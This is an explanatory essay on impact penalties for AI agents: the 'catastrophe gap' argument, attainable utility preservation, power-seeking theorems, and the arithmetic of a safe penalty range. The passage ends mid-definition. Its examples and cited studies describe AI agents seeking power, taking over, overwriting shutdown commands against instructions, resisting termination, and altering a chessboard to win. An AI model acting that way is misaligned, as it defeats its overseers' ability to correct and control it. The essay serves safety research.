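# The catastrophe gap argument for a safe band of impact penalty strength

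## What an impact penalty is and why its strength matters

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective, so that the agent loses some of its task score for each unit of change it causes. An agent, in this literature, is any system that compares possible plans and carries out the one that scores best. The approach is also called impact regularization or low-impact AI. It is appealing because designers might be able to make a machine leave most things alone even if they could never write down everything people care about.

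The designers of an impact penalty must choose its strength, and the catastrophe gap argument is about that choice. The argument's defenders hold that catastrophic plans cause far more impact than useful ones, mainly because catastrophes require power that ordinary work does not. If so, some penalty strength rules out the catastrophes and still leaves the useful work worth doing. The catastrophe gap is the impact of the least impactful catastrophe divided by the impact of the most impactful useful plan that the designers want. Critics reply that the range of suitable strengths may be tiny or nonexistent, or that nobody could find it before something went wrong.

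### Simple goals and capable agents

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers the harmless-sounding goals of making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, and curing one person's cancer. A weak AI will probably pursue these goals as its designers intended, by improving a factory, sorting messages, or looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful AI has more options, and nothing in the goals excludes them. It could make more paperclips by taking over the Earth's resources than by improving any factory, stop the spam by shutting down the internet, and get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying all the cells in her body. The AI could choose these drastic plans without malice or malfunction because they score at least as well as the modest ones on the goals as written, and much better in the paperclip case.

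An impact penalty leaves the AI's goal crude and penalizes the agent for any change it causes. The more obvious fix is to add clauses to the goal, such as "don't kill anyone" and "don't imprison anyone". Armstrong and Levinstein object that this list has to grow with the AI's power, because a more capable agent can do harm in ways that a shorter list did not cover.

A minor version of the problem already occurs in ordinary office work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, an agent noticed that its machine had about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing job and filled the disk. The task included the audio mix but not the state of the disk, and the agent acted as if only the mix mattered.

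### The penalized objective

The whole proposal fits on one line. Write u for the task score, I for impact and λ for the penalty weight. The agent then picks the plan with the highest value of

u − λI

The task score u is the number that the agent's stated goal assigns to a plan, before any penalty. Impact I comes from an impact measure, a rule that gives each plan a non-negative number for how much it changes the world or the agent's power. The penalty weight λ works as a price, namely the amount of task score that one unit of impact costs, so a higher weight makes the agent more cautious. (Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for the weight and R for impact. Alexander Turner, whose work comes up below, uses R for 1/λ, which makes the letter R a trap for anyone who reads both.)

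Armstrong and Levinstein also want u to have an upper limit, and they want scores near that limit to be not too hard to reach. Without a limit, a plan's score could be large enough to exceed the penalty for an enormous impact, whatever the penalty's weight. They put no limit on the penalty itself.

Impact is measured from a zero point, usually inaction. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with the world in which it was never successfully switched on. They suggest keeping that second world possible by sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Later researchers often compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Zero impact does not guarantee safety under either convention. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give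 the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

Two more terms describe plans from the designers' side. A useful plan does the job well enough for the designers and harms nobody seriously. A catastrophe is a plan whose results the designers must exclude at any price, such as the agent seizing control from people. Plenty of bad outcomes fall in between, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a way to say how far along a given outcome lies. They use two reference values. Baseline value is what the designers can expect if nobody deploys an agent at all. Orthogonal value is what they could expect from a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, which is roughly a world without the benefits that people have built up. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η,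 a number between 0 and 1, when

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In Marklund and colleagues' toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent counts as catastrophic to degree one half if it brings the value down to 3.9 or lower. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm because it also brings the value below the baseline, but it hardly moves the value toward the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues grade the expected results of a whole agent design, while the catastrophe gap argument sorts individual plans, but the argument depends on the same distinction between breaking something and undoing what people have achieved.

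The agent scores each plan by u − λI, where u is the plan's task score, I is its measured impact, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The formula doesn't label plans as useful or catastrophic, and a catastrophic plan may well have the higher task score. In that case, only the penalty λI can keep the agent from choosing it.

### What an impact measure compares

One family of measures compares features of the world with and without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by millions or billions of coarse and varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Counting every physical difference would make every plan's impact look enormous, because any action rearranges atoms and the differences spread. The agent estimates the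 probability of each combination of feature values if it runs, and the probability if it had never started. In their simplest version, impact is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any combination. The individual features have no special importance, but with so many unrelated ones on the list, the hope is that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

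Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by changes in the agent's own abilities. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe in *Conservative Agency* that damage tends to affect many goals at once. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilled paint with every goal that involves a clean factory floor. The goal that the designers should have specified is probably among those affected, even if nobody knows what it is. The designers therefore choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and AUP compares how well the agent could achieve each of them after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. This literature calls the ability to achieve a wide range of goals "power", and AUP penalizes gaining it as well as losing it. It penalizes gains because an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve almost any goal better than it could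 if switched off, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for avoiding shutdown.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give a plain version of the formula. An agent that takes action a in situation s receives

r(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here r is the ordinary reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an action changes this value from 10 to 9 for one and from 4 to 7 for the other. The average size of the changes is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so at a weight of 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.2.

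The formula applies to single actions, while the catastrophe gap argument is about whole plans. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) connects the two (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, first author of both AUP papers). A plan's task score is its total reward, and its impact is its total penalty before multiplication by λ. Both totals give less weight to later steps.

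### Too much weight and too little

Designers can set the penalty weight λ too high or too low. If it is very high, the penalty for even a small impact outweighs any gain from the task, and the best plan is to do nothing. If it is close to zero, the penalty stops mattering and the agent is an ordinary maximizer again. TurnTrout proves both limits for any finite set of plans: the best plan is the highest-scoring of the lowest-impact plans when λ is high enough, and a plan with the highest task score overall when λ is low enough. Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the same dilemma in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. Setting λ too low is the more serious mistake, because the agent could then do what the penalty was meant to prevent, whereas an idle agent wastes the designers' time.

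Both failures are easy to produce in small experiments. In the simple grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode. The agent could then no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so finishing reduced its measured ability to zero. Turner and colleagues had scaled the penalty so that this total loss counted as exactly 1, which made the net reward for finishing 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. At any weight above 1 the net reward was negative, and the agent never finished. At small weights, side effects returned in a level where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. The later AUP experiments used SafeLife, a much more complex game in which cells live and die, and Turner and colleagues report that the agent stopped moving entirely at high enough weights.

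Language models can fail in the same way. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents with a penalty for breaking procedural rules, such as acting before checking a precondition. When they used the penalty without a reward for completing the task, task success fell to zero in every training run, which they call the inaction trap. Their penalty counts rule violations and is not an impact measure, but u − λI also reduces to a penalty with no task score as λ grows without limit.

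Choosing the weight is still a problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use an AUP-style objective to restrain modern AI agents, and they name the choice of penalty level as a key challenge because a weak penalty can allow unsafe actions while a strong one can paralyze the agent.

### Three plans and a safe band

Whether anything lies between the two failures depends on the plans available. Take an agent with only three:

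| Plan | Task score u | Impact I |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.5 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 |

The catastrophic plan has the highest task score, as in the paperclip story, and ten times the impact of the useful plan. With no penalty, the agent carries out the catastrophic plan.

With a penalty of weight λ, inaction is worth 0, the useful plan 0.5 − λ and the catastrophe 1 − 10λ. The useful plan beats inaction when λ is below 0.5. It beats the catastrophe when 0.5 − λ > 1 − 10λ, which means λ is above 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent's best plan is therefore the useful one for every λ between about 0.056 and 0.5, and this range is the safe band.

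| Weight λ | Inaction | Useful plan | Catastrophe | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.90 | Catastrophe |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Catastrophe |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.20 | Useful plan |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | −2.00 | Useful plan |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.10 | −5.00 | Inaction |

In the row for 0.08, the catastrophe is still worth more than doing nothing, and the agent passes it over only because the useful plan is worth even more. The agent prefers the catastrophe to the useful plan only when the catastrophe's extra score, 0.5, exceeds the penalty on its extra impact, 9.

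TurnTrout illustrates this with summer jobs. Mowing a lawn pays 20 dollars for one hour, and a newspaper route pays 45 dollars for four. The route averages 11.25 dollars an hour, but compared with mowing the lawn, it adds only 25 dollars for three more hours, or about 8.33 dollars an hour. A person who values an hour at 10 dollars should therefore mow the lawn rather than deliver papers. The agent makes the same calculation with impact in place of hours, and turns down the catastrophe because it adds too little reward for the extra impact.

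In this example the top of the band is nine times the bottom, so a designer could guess badly and still choose a strength inside it. But the numbers are invented, and they include a useful plan with low impact and a catastrophe with much higher impact. A real agent has far more than three plans, and nobody can list their scores and impacts.

In a paper written in 2015 and posted in 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that a safe band might not exist, because the AI might have to either do nothing or have a large impact. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in 2020, gave conditions under which the band does exist, the main one being a large enough gap in impact between useful plans and catastrophes. The two positions are compatible because Turner's result assumes an impact measure that already rates useful plans as close to inaction and catastrophes as far from it, while Armstrong and Levinstein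 were unsure whether a powerful AI could do anything noticeable and still count as low-impact.

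## The case that catastrophes need far more power than useful work

Turner expected a large gap because he thought catastrophes take far more power than useful jobs do. He set out the idea in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and developed it in *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of posts from 2019 and 2020. Resources, survival and control help with almost any goal, so most agents have a reason to want them. An agent that harms people on a large scale usually does it to get these things, whereas painting one car takes very little of them. If designers penalize the agent for gaining power, it should therefore paint the car without causing a catastrophe, and the designers don't have to write down what people value.

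### Power as a common currency

In the 2018 post, Turner checked AUP's idea of impact against simple cases. Making one paperclip has little impact because the agent can still do many other things with its remaining energy, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact because it would take a long time to undo and the energy would never come back. Gains in ability also vary in impact. An agent that improves one algorithm for its current task hardly changes what else it can do, but an agent that invents powerful general-purpose algorithms becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal.

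Turner proved that an agent cannot change how well it could achieve its own goal without also changing how well it could achieve at least one other goal. A measure that tracked every computable goal would therefore always register progress on the task. No real agent can track them all, but Turner theorized that the choice of auxiliary goals hardly matters for an advanced agent, because power helps with almost any goal. He considered tracking only the goal of staying switched on. Hoarding resources or disabling its off switch makes an agent much better at staying on, whereas making a paperclip does not.

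The agent consults only its own abilities, so the measure doesn't refer to human preferences. Turner counted this among AUP's most startling successes. But Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed a rival impact measure, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and free of human values. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. In one example from this debate, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they will if it is special, and the agent cannot tell whether the spill matters without knowing something about their preferences. This objection is stronger against using impact measures to prevent small side effects than against using them to prevent catastrophes, because people may disagree about small side effects, but nearly all of them lose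 if a machine takes away their ability to decide anything.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. It is an objective catastrophe if it does this to many agents with different goals, as an asteroid strike would. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) explains why an agent with no ill will might cause a catastrophe for people. Two agents, Ogre and Giant, that are each rewarded for having power would be rivals even though their rewards have the same form, just as two agents rewarded for drinking coffee would compete for the coffee. Most agents do not want power for its own sake, but they need resources that others also need, so they are still rivals.

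The conjecture reads: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an optimal policy achieves the goal as well as any rule can. TurnTrout calls a goal aligned if people would want what its optimal policies do, counting only policies that stay optimal as the agent cares more about the future. All other goals are unaligned.

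TurnTrout derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people who still control the future have not suffered a catastrophe, because with energy, resources and time they can build something good again. Human goals can still be achieved after a setback, whereas an agent that valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied a shoe could never achieve its goal once somebody had. The second claim is that, realistically, agents have a reason to take control from people only when it gives them power to pursue their own goals.

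TurnTrout lists several exceptions. A goal that is best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal that values hurting people leads to catastrophe directly. An AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war without seeking power. The conjecture also covers only a single AI acting in the real world or somewhere comparably complex, and leaves out the combined effects of many people deploying such systems.

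If the conjecture is true, the remedy is to tell the agent to do its job without gaining power. Turner called this the conceptual form of AUP. It uses "power" in the everyday sense and does not commit to any formula. A paperclip maker of this kind would not build lots of factories or copy itself. Turner expected it to make narrow improvements to the efficiency of paperclip production instead.

The catastrophe gap argument depends on what "because" means in the conjecture. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Joe Collman compared the conjecture to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That is true, but it does not follow that they would live if they had oxygen. Likewise, an agent with no incentive to seek power might still cause a catastrophe for some other reason. Collman proposed the stronger claim that, for any goal that isn't evil, if the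 optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. The catastrophe gap argument needs at least this stronger claim.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) formalizes part of this reasoning. It models the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent sees the complete state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with some probability. A reward function gives each state a number. The theorems consider every way of shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states. For any reward function, in worlds with certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for most of the shuffled versions. Seeking power means keeping a range of options available. For an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, it also means heading for the larger set of states in which it could end up.

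Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and each state has a different reward. Across all the ways to shuffle these rewards among the states, each state has the highest reward equally often, so avoiding shutdown is best in three quarters of cases. The original theorem guaranteed only "at least half" for this example, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee to at least three quarters. The share of cases where avoiding shutdown is best grows with the number of states where the agent can settle. The same paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

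These theorems are about optimal policies in fully observable environments. Turner acknowledged that this is unrealistic for real-world agents, though he still found the results informative, and his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. "Most reward functions" also means most possible reward functions, and designers do not pick reward functions at random. Turner has since added a warning to posts in the sequence, saying that they wrongly treat a reward function as the agent's goal. He now thinks reward shapes a model's behavior piece by piece during training, so a trained system may not be trying to maximize reward.

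The theorems also do not show how much power an agent would seek. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will pursue it. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. He argues that the theorems do not establish this third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

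*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Thorstad's and Turner's. It defends the idea that power is useful for many goals, but points out that an agent's options often can't be clearly ranked by power, and then the idea doesn't predict what the agent will do. The idea predicts more when the agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad's objection weakens the catastrophe gap argument less than it weakens the usual case for worrying about AI. He disputes claims about what agents will do, but the gap depends on how much power a plan requires, and a takeover requires enormous power whether or not any agent is inclined to attempt one. If Thorstad is right, designers need an impact penalty less, but the gap could still be as wide as Turner hoped. The theorems do little to establish the gap, however, because they concern which options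 offer more power for most goals and don't give the ratio between the impact of catastrophic plans and that of useful ones.

### The factor of ten

Near the end of the sequence, Turner wrote that designers could start with a heavy penalty and steadily reduce it until the agent does something reasonable. He argued that this avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require gaining, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable policies do. The factor of ten was an illustration, and Turner did not measure how much power any real plan would take. The next section covers the theorem behind this procedure.

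He did publish his credences, meaning how likely he thought various statements were:

| Statement | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Conceptual AUP prevents catastrophe, assuming the conjecture | 85% |
| A simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists | 25% |
| Agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary reward signals generally try to take over the world | 75% |

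Multiplying the first two credences gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and the concept works. The 25% is for a solution that someone could write as an explicit formula. He published no credence about the factor of ten.

Even if the conjecture is true, that factor does not follow from it. The conjecture describes a tendency, but the catastrophe gap depends on the least impactful catastrophe. Suppose the most impactful useful plan has an impact of 1. If 99 catastrophic plans have an impact of 100 and one has an impact of 2, the gap is 2.

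Turner also stated the condition in two ways. In one version, catastrophes need ten times the power, and in the other, the formula has to penalize them at least ten times as much as the most impactful reasonable plan that the designers want. The two versions are not equivalent, as one of his own examples shows. On a scale from 0 to 1, he thought an agent could raise its ability to achieve its goal from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. A measure that simply subtracted would give the harmless change (0.4) more than four times the impact of the dangerous one (0.09).

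Turner rescaled the penalty to address this problem. His revised formula divides each gain in ability by what the agent would lose if it did nothing for one step instead of following its best plan, so the impact of a single action is generally at most 1. But a catastrophe that took one decisive action could then score no more than 1, and the factor of ten would hold only if every useful plan scored 0.1 or less over all its steps combined. A catastrophe may well require ten times as much power as useful work without receiving ten times the penalty.

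The amount of power that useful work needs is also uncertain. Shah asked how an agent could optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who is told to make a lot of paperclips this month but not to increase production capacity or upgrade the machines. Shah asked whether that manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to steel that causes fewer defects. He also asked what the rule would mean for an agent whose job was to cure cancer. He agreed that keeping an agent's power low would probably work, but he didn't see how to state the rule so that it allowed ordinary competence.

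Some useful work does need power. Turner conceded that AUP would probably prevent an agent from securing the future on its own, since the agent would need power to stop other dangerous AIs. If designers want an agent to do that job, they need a very impactful plan, and the gap between useful and catastrophic plans could shrink to almost nothing. The case for a tenfold gap is much stronger when the designers only want a task like painting cars done.

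### Catastrophes without a takeover

Krakovna told Turner that she was not convinced of the conjecture. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be global catastrophes, and none requires anyone to take over the world. She thought a superintelligent AI could trigger one fairly easily because the world is fragile. Her example was an AI that designs new viruses in a synthetic biology lab and accidentally lets one escape. The pandemic might kill most or all life on the planet without making the AI any better at earning its reward. Turner's revised formula penalizes only gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, so it would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

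A heavier penalty would not help. Suppose careful lab work has a task score of 0.50, skipping a containment check saves enough time to raise the score to 0.51, and both plans have a measured impact of 1. With a penalty weight of λ, the careless plan is worth 0.51 − λ and the careful one 0.50 − λ, so the agent prefers the careless plan however large λ is.

Turner's conjecture allows for accidents of this kind, as his power grid example shows. But he was concerned with catastrophes that an agent has a reason to cause, and he thought power-seeking might be the main way a sufficiently intelligent system has a large impact. An agent that can plan around human reactions will avoid breaking vases while people can still switch it off. That focus is reasonable for choosing a research problem, but it is a weaker basis for the safe band, because the designers need to exclude the pandemic whether or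 not the agent had a reason to cause it. The catastrophe gap argument therefore covers takeovers much better than accidents.

Krakovna also proposed testing an agent in a simulated world where it could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted to see an agent with Turner's penalty choose the modest plan. It would be worrying if the agent switched directly between takeover and inaction as the penalty changed, because there would then be no safe band.

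### Whether trained agents seek power

Turner's 75% credence about reinforcement learning concerned powerful training methods, and researchers have since looked for signs of power-seeking in language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two of the better-known experiments. In one, AI agents played the strong chess program Stockfish and occasionally altered the board in their own favor, especially when told they could not win by normal play. In the other, models had to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Resisting shutdown is close to the power-seeking Turner had in mind, but altering a chessboard gives an agent very little general power.

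More systematic tests in 2026 found that power-seeking was uncommon. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026) gave ten models realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which breaking an instruction would serve goals such as self-preservation. They varied the stakes, the clarity of the instructions, the monitoring and whether an honest route was open. Across 1,680 samples, most of the models committed such violations occasionally, but two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of them. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had frontier models act as system administrators and looked for behavior such as acquiring resources, hiding actions and resisting termination. They estimated that power-seeking occurred in 0 to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected it every time. Exploiting loopholes in the task and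 resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems.

These studies measure how often models seek power and do not compare how much power useful and catastrophic plans would need. A low rate is good news about the models, but it is not evidence about the size of the gap. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, power-seeking is easier to predict when near-absolute power is available, and the tests offered nothing close to that.

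The effect of training can also change direction partway through. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed the language model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The rate of behavior such as self-preservation, resource acquisition and deception rose from 25.0% before this stage to 46.1% around step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters, it fell from 35.53% to 22.37%. If Turner's prediction holds for more powerful training, the early rise fits it, but someone who stopped at step 200 would have wrongly concluded that the full training run increases such behavior.

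## How a gap in impact yields a safe band

Suppose Turner is right that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any useful plan. Turner's *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* works out arithmetically whether a safe penalty weight then exists. Its proofs need only a list of options, each with a score and a quantity to penalize, so they hold however impact is defined.

TurnTrout's formulas divide impact by R, which equals 1/λ, so every condition of the form "R is above x" becomes "λ is below 1/x".

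### When the agent switches plans

Take two plans, a and b, where b has both the higher task score and the greater impact. The agent prefers b when

u(b) − λI(b) > u(a) − λI(a)

Moving the scores to one side and the impacts to the other gives

λ < (u(b) − u(a)) / (I(b) − I(a))

The right-hand side is b's extra score per unit of extra impact. The agent prefers a when the weight is above that number, prefers b when it is below, and is indifferent when the two are equal. If b had the higher score without any extra impact, the agent would prefer b at every weight, and plan a would be what TurnTrout calls "dominated".

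Imagine a robot whose task is to paint cars and which has six plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Task score u | Impact I |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Paint with the tools at hand | 0.5 | 1 |
| Paint with the same tools and spill some | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Buy a better sprayer first | 0.7 | 2 |
| Rent the workshop next door as well | 0.75 | 5 |
| Take over the city's industry | 1 | 10 |

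At a very high weight, the robot does nothing. As the weight falls, painting with the tools at hand becomes worth doing first, at a weight of 0.5, because it has the most score per unit of impact. The sprayer adds 0.2 to the score and 1 unit of impact, so the robot switches to it at a weight of 0.2. The takeover adds another 0.3 to the score and 8 more units of impact, so it becomes the best plan at a weight of 0.3 / 8, or 0.0375.

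| Weight λ | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Do nothing |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Paint with the tools at hand |
| 0.0375 to 0.2 | Buy a better sprayer first |
| Below 0.0375 | Take over the city's industry |

Two of the six plans are never the best choice at any weight. Painting cleanly dominates spilling paint. Renting the workshop is not dominated, since no other plan scores as much for as little impact, but it beats the sprayer only at weights below about 0.017, where the takeover beats both.

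Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) point out in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that any method that adds up weighted quantities can skip options in this way. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three mining sites. Two yield one mineral each, and the third yields both but has smaller deposits. The owner may prefer the third site, yet there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most money. It is fine for the painting robot to skip the workshop, but it would be a serious problem if it skipped every useful plan.

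### Each plan is best on at most one interval

The switching rule also limits the penalty weights at which a plan can be best. A plan beats a rival with more impact only when the weight is high enough, so each such rival sets a floor, and each rival with less impact sets a ceiling. The plan is best at weights above all its floors and below all its ceilings, which form a single interval if any exist. For the sprayer, the takeover sets the highest floor, 0.0375, and painting with the tools at hand sets the lowest ceiling, 0.2.

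A graph shows the same point. If the weight λ is on the horizontal axis and a plan's penalized value, u − λI, is on the vertical axis, each plan is a straight line that starts at its task score and falls more steeply the greater its impact. At each weight, the agent picks the plan with the highest line. The highest lines form a surface made of straight pieces, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes for weighted goals in general. This surface bends in only one direction, so a line that drops below it as the weight increases cannot return to the top.

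The order of the plans is fixed too. Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024), in *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, study formulas with one main term and one weighted penalty, and they prove that a higher weight never leads to a choice with a larger penalized quantity. To see why, let a be the best plan at weight λ₁ and b the best at a higher weight λ₂. Then

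u(a) − λ₁I(a) ≥ u(b) − λ₁I(b)

u(b) − λ₂I(b) ≥ u(a) − λ₂I(a)

Adding the two lines cancels the scores and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(I(a) − I(b)) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is the larger weight, b cannot have more impact than a.

As designers lower the weight from a high starting value, the agent therefore chooses plans in order of increasing impact. If every catastrophe has more impact than every useful plan, any useful plan the agent chooses will come before any catastrophe. But the agent could still skip the useful plans and choose a catastrophe.

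### Each further gain costs more

In the painting example, the score gained per unit of extra impact fell at each switch, from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.0375. TurnTrout proves that this ratio always falls, in a theorem called "Deals get worse over time".

The summer jobs example shows why. The newspaper route's 11.25 dollars an hour averages one hour at the lawn's rate of 20 dollars and three hours at the marginal rate of about 8.33 dollars. Since the lawn pays more than the average, the other three hours must pay less. Someone who values an hour at 11.25 dollars gains nothing from the route after subtracting the value of their time, but still gains 8.75 dollars from mowing.

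The general proof has the same form. Suppose plan b overtakes plan a at a higher weight than plan c would, and c has a higher score than b. The rate from a to c is then an average of the rates from a to b and from b to c, each counted in proportion to its share of the extra impact. Since the rate from a to b is above that average, the rate from b to c is below it.

The more score a robot can get from harmless plans, the further the designers can lower the penalty weight before a catastrophe becomes worthwhile. A takeover gives the painting robot 0.1 of score per unit of impact compared with doing nothing, but only about 0.056 compared with painting with the tools at hand, and 0.0375 compared with buying the sprayer.

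### One useful plan and one catastrophe

With only inaction, one useful plan and one catastrophe, it is possible to say exactly when a safe band exists. Let the useful plan have score u₁ and impact I₁, and let the catastrophe have a higher score u₂ and a greater impact I₂. The useful plan beats inaction when λ is below u₁ / I₁, and it beats the catastrophe when λ is above (u₂ − u₁) / (I₂ − I₁). The safe band is therefore

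(u₂ − u₁) / (I₂ − I₁) < λ < u₁ / I₁

There are weights in this range only if the left side is smaller than the right. Multiplying out both denominators gives u₂I₁ − u₁I₁ < u₁I₂ − u₁I₁. The term u₁I₁ drops out, leaving u₂I₁ < u₁I₂, or

I₂ / I₁ > u₂ / u₁

A safe band exists if and only if the ratio of the catastrophe's impact to the useful plan's impact exceeds the ratio of their task scores. If the catastrophe has ten times the impact, for example, it must score less than ten times as much as the useful plan.

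The band's relative width follows from the same two ratios. Dividing its upper edge by its lower edge gives

(I₂ / I₁ − 1) / (u₂ / u₁ − 1)

For a tenfold gap in impact, the width varies enormously with the scores:

| Catastrophe's score ÷ useful plan's score | Upper edge ÷ lower edge |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 1.125 |
| 10 or more | No band |

Suppose the useful plan scores only 0.08 with an impact of 1, while the catastrophe scores 1 with an impact of 10. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the catastrophe's net score is 0, the same as inaction, and the useful plan's is −0.02. As the weight falls below 0.1, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe.

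So a factor of ten is not enough by itself. The useful plan must also earn a fair share of the available score. Armstrong and Levinstein asked for scores near the upper limit to be fairly easy to reach, which makes the ratio condition easier to meet. If the useful plan earns 0.9 out of a possible 1, a catastrophe can score at most about 1.11 times as much, and even a twofold gap in impact gives a band whose upper edge is nine times its lower edge.

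With several catastrophes, the useful plan has to beat each of them, and the least impactful one is not always the hardest to beat. Suppose the useful plan has a score of 0.5 and an impact of 1. To beat a catastrophe with a score of 0.6 and an impact of 10, it needs a penalty weight above about 0.011, but to beat one with a score of 1 and an impact of 20, it needs a weight above about 0.026.

Designers could avoid the dependence on scores by replacing the penalty with a hard cap, so that the agent takes the highest-scoring plan whose impact is within a limit. Any limit from I₁ up to just below I₂ would be safe, and the relative width of that range is the catastrophe gap. TurnTrout agrees that the condition is simpler for caps but prefers the penalty, partly because it accounts for diminishing returns. With a cap of 5, the painting robot would rent the workshop and more than double its impact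 for an extra 0.05 of score. It would not do this at any penalty weight. In many cases, though, the cap has the wider safe range. With a tenfold gap, the penalty's band is wider only if the catastrophe scores less than 1.9 times as much as the useful plan.

### The buffer theorem

Real agents usually have too many plans to check one by one. TurnTrout's algorithm finds the best plan for every weight, but its running time can grow with the square of the number of plans. Estimating when a single plan will appear is also hard, because the general guarantee depends on how close the next-lower score is. If a computer stores scores to about seven decimal places, that score may be only 0.0000001 away, and the guarantee then covers only weights about ten million times lower than the plan's impact would suggest.

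TurnTrout's main result, Theorem 11, avoids the list of plans. It needs four numbers:

- I_cat, an impact that every catastrophe reaches or exceeds
- I_sat, an impact that no satisfactory plan exceeds, leaving out dominated plans
- u_lo, the lowest satisfactory score
- u_hi, the highest satisfactory score

TurnTrout calls a plan "satisfactory" if it does the job well enough. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has zero impact.

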